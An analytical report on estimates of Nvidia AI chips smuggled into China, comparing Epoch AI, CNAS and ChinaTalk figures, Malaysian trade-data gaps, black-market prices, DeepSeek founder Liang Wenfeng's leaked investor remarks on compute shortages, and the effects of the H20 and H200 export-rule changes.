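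Under the middle assumptions, three quarters of Supermicro's 141,000 H100e, half of Megaspeed's 111,000 and all of the remaining 30,000 add up to 191,000. Eighty percent of that is about 153,000, a little over half of what the cases allege.

The other adjustment is upwards, for smuggling that nobody noticed, and it is much larger. As an illustration with round values, suppose that half of the alleged compute arrived and that the known cases cover a quarter of all smuggling. The total is then

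282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's Monte Carlo simulation gives a median estimate of about 530,000 from the diversion evidence. The result depends heavily on the detection rate, meaning the share of smuggled compute that known cases cover.

| Detection rate | Total in the illustration (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,410,000 |
| 25 percent | 564,000 |
| 80 percent | 176,000 |

These are the lowest, middle and highest detection rates that Epoch AI considers plausible, although a note in the same report puts the highest at 60 percent, which would give a total of 235,000. The totals in the table span almost the same range as the full diversion estimate of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection matters far more than uncertainty about any single case.

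Epoch AI bases its central detection rate of 25 percent partly on research into other crimes, including detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover that offender's earlier shipments.

However, tax authorities have far more staff than the agencies that look for smuggled chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) counted six American export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security spent $55 million on enforcing all its export controls in 2024, while smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals. These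 limited enforcement resources suggest a detection rate below 25 percent.

The size of the known cases, however, suggests that the total is lower than in the illustration. There, the undetected trade comes to 423,000 H100e, as much as three more Supermicro schemes at their full alleged size, and schemes that large are hard to hide. The illustration also uses a single detection rate, which is probably too simple. But if investigators found half of the large schemes and a tenth of the small ones, the same cases would imply a total of about 500,000 H100e, so the central estimate does not depend much on this simplification.

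### From the resale market to a total

Epoch AI estimated resales by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, in line with what American newspapers had found, and 20 to 200 in 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. A typical seller might sell 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For the months of the H20 ban, Epoch AI allowed for annual rates of up to 40,000 chips per seller, because one seller had reportedly sold almost $400 million worth.

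With middle values for 2024, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through this market, because some buyers arrange their own imports. Dividing by 0.82 gives about 146,000 chips for the year. The simulation's total for both years is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

This method has a weakness that the diversion method lacks. Sellers' volumes differ by a factor of almost 60, and the figures come from traders who may exaggerate to attract customers. Brokers may also sell the same chips to each other before they reach a user, so adding up sales may count some chips more than once.

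### Blending the two

Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion estimate (median 530,000) than to the other estimate (median 700,000), because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate was still closer to the higher median, at 660,000, because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two distributions, not their medians, and both distributions have a long tail of very high values.

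Suppose, for example, that each of the two methods gives 300,000, 500,000 or one million chips with equal probability. Each has a median of 500,000. But if one averages a random draw from each, the nine possible results have a median of 650,000, because a single high draw raises the average a lot. Extreme results also become rarer, since both draws have to be extreme.

Averaging in this way narrowed the interval, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than the lower bound of either method alone. That would be reasonable if the two methods' errors were unrelated, but the methods share some evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the evidence on resale, and some of the chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in 2025 may have come from the Supermicro scheme. The interval should therefore probably be wider, particularly at the low end.

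### CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two other estimates are somewhat lower. Grunewald and Fist put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, they had given even odds that the number for 2024 would exceed 12,500.

According to the summary that CNAS published with the paper, the model simulates two smuggling routes into China. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in other countries. In the second, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying large numbers of chips from server makers and sending some of them to China. The inputs, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, come from press reports where possible.

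As a check, Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese shopping websites and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for individual chips. Among sellers who disclosed their stock, the average was 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for chip listings. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives about 98,000 chips at the end of 2024. This figure is rough at best, because few sellers disclosed their stock and some listings were probably fake. On the other hand, large deals would not normally appear on a shopping site.

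ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e includes the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Zakaria counted each of those chips as one H100e and added 312,000 H100e from a similar simulation of 2025. The 2025 figure was 240,000 before news of the Supermicro charges, which accounted for the entire increase.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | Same as CNAS | 169,000 |
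| Chips in 2025 | None | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | None | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e in total | None | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Most of the figures in the table come from Epoch AI, which reran the CNAS model and got 136,000 chips. The researchers disagree more about the quality of the chips than about their number. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes that more of them were H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their combined computing power tripled.

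The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are far from independent. ChinaTalk's 2024 figure and Epoch AI's assumptions about the number and size of sellers both come from CNAS, and all three estimates rely on the same few newspaper investigations. If the traders those reporters met were unusually prone to exaggeration, all three totals would be too high.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. That could be Epoch AI's total of 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e, which measures computing power rather than the number of chips. Either way, the article repeats an existing estimate and doesn't add a fourth.

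Later reports could raise or lower the total. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that Nvidia now says it has found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's missing chips. If so, Epoch AI's diversion estimate should fall by more than a quarter. But he also cites a report in The Information that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion through companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That report is based on two people who know her. At the Supermicro case's price per unit of computing power, $7.5 billion would buy over 400,000 H100e. It is unclear how many of these chips are already counted in the known cases. If most are not, the low end of Epoch AI's range is no longer plausible.

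### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs records provide a way to check smuggling estimates without relying on reporters or prosecutors. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026), Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China for the same trade.

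Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap. An exporter in Malaysia has good reason to hide a shipment of banned chips, but the importer in China does not, because China does not enforce American export rules. The exporter can therefore declare the shipment as something harmless, while the importer declares it as servers. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes one such shipment, which its senders had falsely declared as electric components.

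But countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons:

- A Malaysian company may ship servers to Hong Kong, so that Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China later records an import from Malaysia.
- Goods may pass through a Malaysian free trade zone without entering Malaysia's export figures.
- The two countries may classify the same machine differently, for example as a complete server and as computer parts.
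- Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values do not.

Freight and insurance add only a few percent, so they cannot explain a sixfold gap between the figures. The other explanations could account for much more of it, and smugglers use some of the same routes. The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that officials found 72 servers with advanced chips in the airport's free trade zone, on their way to another Asian country. Some of China's $3.8 billion must have been legal, since the figure covers servers in general and Chinese companies could buy H20s until April 2025.

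The timing of the gap would help distinguish between these explanations. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Malaysia has required permits to export American AI chips only since July 2025. Exporters had less reason to deceive Malaysian customs before then, so a gap that widened sharply afterwards would suggest deliberate concealment. Teoh also reports that Malaysia's trade ministry is now checking whether imported chips have left the country.

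Even if smuggling explains the whole $3.2 billion gap, the gap does not confirm the larger totals. That sum would buy about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case, or 90,000 if the importers declared black-market prices twice as high. Both figures are well below 660,000, though Malaysia is only one of several routes.

Shipments worth $3.2 billion would be easy to hide among Malaysia's legitimate imports. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 alone, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, so that growth is not itself a sign of smuggling.

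Records of individual shipments document far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, roughly a thousandth of the cost of 660,000 H100e. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, but any large total still comes mostly from inference rather than traced shipments.

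### Leaks, shortages and black-market prices

If smugglers supplied a third of China's compute, the export controls are failing to stop many chips from reaching China, and Grunewald and Fist conclude that the controls are not working as intended. Heavy smuggling is also evidence that Chinese buyers are short of chips, because companies do not normally break the law and give up the manufacturer's support to get something they already have plenty of.

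Black-market prices can help us judge which conclusion matters more, which we can't determine from the number of smuggled chips. If smuggling is easy, competition among smugglers should keep the black-market price close to the legal one, and buyers will get most of what they want. The black-market price should be several times the legal one if smuggling is difficult and buyers are desperate.

The reported prices lie between these extremes. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The broker described earlier roughly doubled his money, but another bought 4,800 chips for $180 million and sold them for $230 million, a markup of only 28 percent. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 were not substantially more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States, and that they arrived within weeks.

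These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they use different comparisons. The second broker had already paid $37,500 per chip, 50% more than the $25,000 the first one paid. A legal buyer in America may also have to pay a dealer's margin on top of the manufacturer's price. Buying illegally therefore probably costs less than twice as much as buying legally.

A markup of this size works much like a tax. Suppose a Chinese developer has a billion dollars to spend on chips. It can buy 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or 20,000 at $50,000 each. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, having half as many chips delays the developer by about seven and a half months. With a 28 percent markup, the delay would be less than three months.

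That calculation assumes smugglers can fill an order of any size at the same price, which is doubtful. The deals reporters described involved hundreds or thousands of chips, while the largest American data centres have hundreds of thousands. ChinaTalk also points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips. A developer that needs a few thousand chips may face only a moderate shortage, but one that wants to match the biggest American training runs may not be able to buy enough at any price.

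Rental prices are the strongest evidence against a severe shortage. The *Financial Times*, cited by CNAS, reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. If chips were scarce everywhere in China, rents should have been higher. Perhaps the cheap chips were mostly in small data centres unsuitable for large training runs, but buyers who could use them were evidently not short of compute at the time.

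Evidence from 2025 suggests that buyers turned to smugglers when they had no good legal alternative. Epoch AI reports that demand for black-market chips appeared to fall after Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July. It is unclear whether demand recovered when Beijing later limited H20 imports.

Smuggling has eased China's shortage but has not come close to ending it. China had two million H100e at the end of 2025, and would have had about 1.3 million without the 660,000 that were smuggled. Even with the smuggled chips, it had only about a tenth of the world's AI compute. The prices from 2024 fit a moderate shortage better than a severe one, at least for buyers who needed no more than a few thousand chips.

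## What Chinese developers say about their shortage of chips

Chinese AI developers have complained of a chip shortage since at least 2024. The most detailed complaint comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who spoke privately to investors in May 2026. A transcript leaked two months later and is probably genuine. Liang and others describe a serious shortage for research and for training much larger models. The shortage for serving users seems milder and comes and goes.

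### Public statements from 2024 to April 2026

Liang started DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The fund already had a cluster of about 10,000 A100s (roughly 3,000 H100e), according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview in the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves. In July 2024 Liang told the same publication that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of the 2024 interview, adds that High-Flyer paid all of DeepSeek's costs and that the company had no plans to raise money, so Liang was not pitching to investors.

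He blamed chips for only part of the problem. In the same interview, he estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. A factor of two came from how they designed and trained their models, and another from how efficiently they used data. More chips would not directly remove either disadvantage, but they would give researchers more chances to find better methods.

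DeepSeek made a similar complaint in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2. It attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer arithmetic operations than its leading rivals had used in training. This is plausible, because models learn most of their facts in pre-training, and a bigger model trained on more text retains more of them. DeepSeek also said that V3.2 had to write longer answers to match the quality of its best rivals and did worse on complex tasks, but it did not blame a lack of compute for either weakness.

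DeepSeek then acted on its diagnosis by training with more compute. The main training run of V4-Pro, released four months after V3.2, used about three times as much compute as that of V3, the model on which DeepSeek had built V3.2.

In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years was 20 percent or less. He estimated that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much compute, and said they spent much of it on research into the next generation of models. At Alibaba, serving customers used up most of the supply. If Lin was right, a shortage of chips for inference can also hurt research, because chips that are serving customers aren't available for experiments. Alibaba is one of China's richest technology companies, so the problem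 was not confined to start-ups.

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said at the same conference that the gap with the United States might be widening. The reason he gave was that American companies keep most of their best models closed, rather than anything about chips, so the success of Chinese open models can make China's position look stronger than it is. His remark is evidence about the size of the lag but does little to explain its cause.

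When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it warned customers that a shortage of high-end compute severely limited how much traffic V4-Pro could handle. It expected to cut the price sharply in the second half of the year, once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems became available in quantity. This is more useful than a general complaint because DeepSeek named the affected product and the hardware it expected to ease the shortage, so later events could prove it wrong.

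### How the investor meeting became public

DeepSeek held an online meeting for investors on 20 May 2026, near the end of its first outside funding round. A month later, Liu (2026) called it an already legendary "four-hour meeting" in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*. In late July a Chinese transcript began to circulate as a PDF. The China newsletter Sinocism (2026) published a bilingual text. Momentum Works (2026) published part of the discussion in English in *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, warning that the text comes from an unofficial recording that Liang has not confirmed.

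DeepSeek has not authenticated the transcript either. It did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions, and Bloomberg could not verify the text (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).

The evidence that the transcript is genuine is still fairly good. Journalists had reported some of its contents before the leak. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) appeared two days after the meeting and gave the same account of Liang's priorities. In June, GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) reported that he had asked investors not to recruit his staff, and in the transcript he calls a stable team the one interest he can't compromise on. A forger could have started from these reports, but would still have had to invent hours of rambling, technical and sometimes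 contradictory talk. Liang also behaved as if the transcript was real. Fan and Li's sources say that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round partly because he was frustrated by online reports of his comments.

The individual numbers are less reliable than the text as a whole. The full Chinese transcript has many errors typical of speech-recognition software, and a reader can spot a wrong word from context but not a misheard digit. For example, Liang appears to say at one point that DeepSeek cannot afford to "call" the largest models, where he must have meant "train".

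### What DeepSeek had and what it wanted

Liang told the investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," according to Zhang's article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He mainly meant chips. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. That is about 1 percent of the compute inside China and 3 percent of what xAI owned at the end of 2025.

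Liang said that he chose the size of DeepSeek's models based on what its chips could train, and that the company was far from the point where making models larger stops improving them. He believed that the largest Chinese models used tens of billions of parameters for each token, while the largest American ones used about 800 billion. American companies do not publish these numbers, so his figure may be wrong. The table compares what he said DeepSeek had with what he said it would need to train a model of that size.

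| | Chips, according to Liang | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's stock in May 2026 | 20,000 H-series equivalents | 20,000 |
| Huawei's allocation to DeepSeek | 16,000 Ascend 950s | 8,000 |
| Training an 800-billion-parameter model on Nvidia chips | 50,000 GB300s | 125,000 |
| The same on Huawei chips | 200,000 Ascend 950s | 100,000 |

These numbers are roughly consistent. Suppose DeepSeek trained such a model on 33 trillion tokens, the same amount as V4-Pro. At the efficiency assumed in the earlier worked example, 125,000 H100e would finish training in about 37 days. DeepSeek's 20,000 would need seven and a half months, compared with two weeks for V4-Pro.

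Seven and a half months is slow but possible, and Liang admitted that DeepSeek could force through a run of that size. But he said it could not do enough research beforehand. If the trial runs needed six times the compute of the final run, as in the earlier example, they would occupy all 20,000 chips for almost four years.

He hoped to increase the next model to about 150 billion parameters per token and thought that training could start at the end of 2026 at best. On the same assumptions, the trial runs for that model would take 20,000 chips about eight and a half months, so runs started in May 2026 would end in early 2027. The factor of six is only an illustration, and DeepSeek was expecting more machines, but his timetable is also roughly what one would expect from a company short of compute for experiments.

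Liang seems to have exaggerated when he said that DeepSeek could not afford to train an 800-billion-parameter model even with all 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) from the funding round. At the price in Megaspeed's records, $3.4 million per 72-chip rack, 50,000 GB300s would cost about $2.4 billion. Even at twice that price, they would cost less than $5 billion. He may have been including research, buildings and electricity.

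DeepSeek's more immediate problem was finding chips to buy, rather than paying for them. Liang said he would gladly spend all the money on Nvidia chips within six months, and pay a premium for them. But he thought DeepSeek's purchasing department would be doing extremely well if it spent 20 billion yuan in 2026. At the black-market price of about $50,000 for an H100, that sum would buy roughly 59,000 chips, three times as many as DeepSeek had.

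Liang also attributed part of the gap with the United States to two problems that would remain if Washington lifted the export controls. He said that Chinese companies invested far less capital than American ones, and he complained that China spread its compute over too many developers, while in the United States about three companies had most of it.

### How far behind, and why

Within a few sentences, Liang put the lag at 12 months, 12 to 18 months and 6 to 12 months, then summed it up as two years. Zhang reports it as 12 to 18 months, while Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives 6 to 18 months. Elsewhere in the meeting, Liang said that Chinese models might be good enough to replace foreign ones by the end of the year. He was evidently guessing, so his numbers should not count as a measurement.

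He was much firmer about the cause, attributing all the visible differences between the two countries, including differences in talent, to compute. He argued that Chinese and American developers recruit from the same pool of Chinese graduates, and that who stays and who goes abroad is largely chance. Those who stay can run fewer experiments, so they learn less.

This theory doesn't fit Liang's own numbers very well. He said DeepSeek had used about a twentieth of the Americans' compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, a twentyfold disadvantage should produce a lag of about 33 months, but the lags he named were all shorter. Either DeepSeek was making up part of the difference in some other way or its disadvantage was less than twentyfold. Liang offered one explanation, that a follower has more time to find clever and efficient ways of doing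 what others have already done.

### Huawei's chips and "noncompliant" ones

Liang was optimistic about the quality of Huawei's chips. He counted four Ascend 950s as one Nvidia GB300, said the 950 came two years later than comparable Nvidia products, and expected the remaining software problems to disappear within a year. But he expected Huawei to still make too few chips in 2026, 2027 and probably 2028, though not in five years' time. DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends are about 1.5 percent of the 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Liang said the big internet companies were getting more than 100,000.

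He also gave some support to critics who say the controls are building up Nvidia's Chinese competitors. He thought Nvidia was causing its own downfall. It would be hard to replace in a normal market, he said, but developers who can't buy its chips have to make Chinese ones work.

He then said that DeepSeek could manage with so few Ascends because it could buy some "noncompliant" chips (不合规的卡), so the internet companies needed the Ascends more. DeepSeek was buying the 950 mainly to help Huawei improve its software. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* singles out this remark as revealing.

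Liang did not say which rules prohibited these chips. He probably meant Nvidia chips that American law keeps out of China. He could also have meant chips that the Chinese government did not want companies to import, since it had its own limits on foreign chips by then.

Other remarks make the first reading more likely. Liang said that DeepSeek had built all its own clusters, so he was probably not talking about renting chips abroad. Nearly all the machines due in the following months were Nvidia's. The 16,000 Ascends would have increased DeepSeek's peak compute by about 40 percent, but he called that quantity not very significant. He must therefore have expected far larger deliveries from elsewhere. Some of these could have been H200s, which Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell since January.

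If the transcript is accurate, it strengthens the American accusation that DeepSeek used smuggled chips, because the source is the company's chief executive rather than an anonymous official. But Liang said only that DeepSeek could buy such chips, not that it had trained V4 on them.

Companies linked to Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed, invested in DeepSeek and promised it Nvidia chips, according to three people with direct knowledge cited in The Information's *Alice Huang’s Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips*. The promise doesn't show that DeepSeek received the chips, but the investors presumably thought the company needed them.

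### Where Liang said chips were not the problem

At another point in the meeting, Liang told the investors that DeepSeek lacked neither money nor resources. He said the only serious risk to the company was losing its staff, and that other setbacks might make it a year late but would not stop it. He was saying that a shortage of chips delays DeepSeek without preventing it from reaching its goal, so his claim about resources can be reconciled with what he said about chips, even though the two seem to conflict.

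He also said that DeepSeek did not need more chips for some of its work. For example, he thought that customer demand, rather than compute, would limit revenue from selling businesses access to its models. A server paid for itself in about ten months, so he would have bought more if there had been enough work for them. This is hard to reconcile with the April 2026 notice, unless DeepSeek's supply had improved a great deal in a month.

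Another was labelled data, which people prepare by hand so that a model can learn from good examples. Liang thought that American developers were well ahead here, and he had about half of his core researchers working on it. In Momentum Works' translation, he says that the work can only expand at a pace that "isn't set by money or cards", cards being chips. Chinese developers had started seriously only six months earlier and needed time. (Earlier in the meeting he had blamed the high cost of labelling, so money probably mattered too.)

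Liang also said that the research he considered most important took ideas and very little compute. He believed that the next big step in AI would be continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning on the job as a new employee does. Nobody yet knew how to achieve it, and he compared the search to a lucky dip that anyone could enter. A good idea would presumably still need large experiments before it became a product, so DeepSeek might face the chip shortage again then.

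### Rationing and price rises

Complaints are easy to make, so companies' actions are a useful check on them. In February 2025, soon after its R1 model made it famous, DeepSeek stopped selling credit for its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. It said its servers were overstretched, and resumed sales about three weeks later. In January 2026, Zhipu cut daily sales of its subscription for programmers to a fifth of their previous level because users were overloading its systems at busy times. In February, it raised the price by at least 30 percent.

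A company loses revenue when it turns away paying customers, so doing so is better evidence of a shortage than a complaint is. But it shows a shortage only at that moment, because a sudden jump in demand can overwhelm a developer that usually has enough chips. American developers also limit how much their customers can use. Zhipu's price rise is weaker evidence, since a company with a popular product may raise its price even when it has enough chips.

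Liang said DeepSeek had rationed one of its models by setting a high price, because it feared too much demand. It later cut the price to a quarter of that, and employees cheered in the staff chat group. Liang presented the cut as an example of restraint, which Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, says technology founders are not known for.

Liang did not name the model, but it was probably V4-Pro. If so, the cut came within a month of DeepSeek's April notice, long before the Ascend systems that were supposed to make it possible arrived in large numbers. Most of DeepSeek's 20,000 H-series equivalents arrived around that time, which suggests it had been short of chips before.

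However, Liang also said that halving or doubling the price made little difference to how much people used DeepSeek's models. If he was right, a high price would have done little to hold back demand. Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek expected more customers for V4-Pro than it got.

### Who gains by pleading scarcity

Chinese developers can use complaints about chips to excuse delays, attract subsidies and show investors what their money is for. The complaints may also persuade Beijing to let in more of Nvidia's chips.

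But developers also have reasons not to plead scarcity. Every complaint suggests to Washington that the controls are working, and undercuts the Chinese government's message of self-reliance. Complaints can also put off customers. Lin's remarks were awkward for Alibaba because it sells computing power to other companies, and he was saying in public that its supply was stretched.

Liang was speaking to investors, so he had some reason to exaggerate, though less than most founders. According to Liu, DeepSeek had already chosen most of the investors by the time of the meeting, and according to Sinocism's text, Liang's own contribution was 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan. He also said things that a salesman would normally leave out, such as that he might struggle to spend the investors' money and that DeepSeek could buy noncompliant chips. The moderator asked everyone not to record the meeting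 or pass on sensitive details such as the number of chips. Someone ignored this request, and ChinaTalk wonders which of the investors wanted to undermine Liang's plans.

Liang's account of how many chips DeepSeek had, and how hard it was to buy more, therefore deserves considerable weight, because he was in a position to know, he spoke in private, and the admissions could hurt him. His view that compute explains every difference with the United States deserves much less. He could not observe what his researchers would have achieved with as many chips as their American counterparts had, and this explanation makes his researchers look good.

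Executives of listed companies often have the opposite incentive, to reassure shareholders that they have enough chips. In May 2025, a month after Washington restricted the H20, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that the company had a strong stockpile and enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. He may well have been right about training, since Tencent was not then trying to match the largest American runs. But seven months later the company signed its $1.2 billion contract for Blackwell chips in Japan, so it evidently had a use for more.

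## What happened when the rules changed

Chinese companies looked for substitutes when Washington cut off chips and tried to buy chips when it loosened its rules, as one would expect of companies short of compute. It is harder to tell whether more chips would have given them better models, because Beijing kept most of the chips out both times Washington loosened its rules, in July 2025 and January 2026. The November 2026 rule on overseas rental is too recent to have visibly slowed the development of any model.

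### The H20 halt of 2025

The H20 is best at running models for users, so if a shortage of H20s was limiting Chinese AI, it should have led to tighter usage limits and a search for other chips more than to worse models. By ChinaTalk's count, China imported about 1.5 million H20s in the roughly 16 months before the halt, or about 93,000 a month. At that rate, three months without imports meant roughly 280,000 fewer chips, equal to 42,000 H100e.

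Companies looked for other chips and moved more of their training abroad from April 2025. In about the same months, smugglers sold the equivalent of an estimated 44,000 H100s inside China. The smuggled chips replaced roughly all the arithmetic speed lost in the halt. They replaced much less of the lost capacity to serve users, because an H20 moves 4 terabytes a second to and from memory and even a B200 moves only 8. Measured by memory speed, they made up for at most a sixth of the loss.

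But Blackwell chips were becoming common in foreign data centres that spring, and Chinese developers would have wanted them even if they could still buy H20s. Tencent said in May that it had plenty of chips. Chinese developers also kept releasing strong models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 in July, though they had presumably trained them largely on chips they already had.

Washington allowed H20 sales to China again in July. A shortage should have led to a rush of imports, but Beijing prevented one. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. ChinaTalk's count includes no H20s bought after April 2025. Because the supply hardly changed, the episode can't show what more H20s would have done for Chinese AI.

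### The H200 opening of 2026

The H200 looked like a better test, because it is good at training and has over six times the processing power of the H20. In December 2025, before the terms were public, McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China three million H200s in a year. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had split them equally, each would have had enough for a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

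The January rule allowed far fewer chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that the cap of half of American sales would let in about 890,000. Its *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* projects that this would increase China's processing power by over 250 percent relative to a 2026 baseline.

That percentage is misleading without the baseline. Since an H200 counts as one H100e, the baseline can't be more than about 356,000 H100e, a fifth of what China already had inside its borders. The full allowance would have increased that existing stock by about half. That is still a lot, roughly four fifths of what all Chinese chipmakers will probably produce in the year.

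IAPS also calculated that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as Colossus 2 had in March 2026. By August, Colossus 2 had about four times that much, so DeepSeek would have needed further large deliveries to keep up. The gain in DeepSeek's capacity to serve users might have lasted longer. In theory, 100,000 H200s would let it serve over 800 million people a month, about as many as OpenAI reported.

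Very little of this happened. Washington had approved about ten buyers by May 2026. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received chips in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Those chips had to go to Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

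By early November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong, according to unnamed people quoted in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The chips in Hong Kong alone were two thirds of what IAPS thought the rule would allow. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all the chips in Hong Kong must have arrived in the following four months. Chan's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that later in November Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China.

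At the efficiency assumed earlier, 10,000 H200s could complete the main training run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in four weeks. But they are a small addition for a company like Tencent. Its capital spending rose more than sixfold in a year to 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). Even at black-market prices, 10,000 H200s would cost less than a tenth of that. Their effect on Tencent's models would be very hard to separate from that of its other purchases.

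### Why Beijing turned chips away

Chinese companies were clearly short of chips, although the government did not seem to be, since it left 600,000 of them in Hong Kong. One of AsiaOne's sources said that by the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, over twice the $50,000 that brokers had charged for H100-class chips in earlier deals. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a banned B300 system cost $2.8 million. If that system had the usual eight chips, the buyer paid about seven times as much per chip as Megaspeed had agreed to pay for Blackwells.

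ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. At list price, the orders came to over $35 billion, nearly twice Alibaba and Tencent's combined capital investment in the third quarter. Companies sometimes order more than they need when they expect to receive only part of it, and asking prices don't show what buyers actually paid. Even so, a threefold price rise is hard to explain if chips were plentiful. The shortage was probably much worse in late 2026 than in 2024, when smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones.

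Beijing may have kept the H200s out because it was holding out for Blackwells. McGuire had explained its earlier refusal of the H20 in a similar way, calling it "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". He reasoned that any American chips would help China, so Beijing was either holding out for better ones or failing to grasp how few its own companies could make. He thought the first far more likely. Washington did then offer the much better H200, as his theory would predict, but Beijing restricted that too. If it was holding out for Blackwells, the tactic had failed by November, when Nvidia stopped shipping even the H200.

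The desire to protect Chinese chipmakers explains more of the details. Officials reportedly told companies in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. Such a policy would guarantee customers for Huawei with the least harm to AI developers, since Chinese chips are weakest at training. TrendForce also says the government actively encourages companies to adopt domestic chips.

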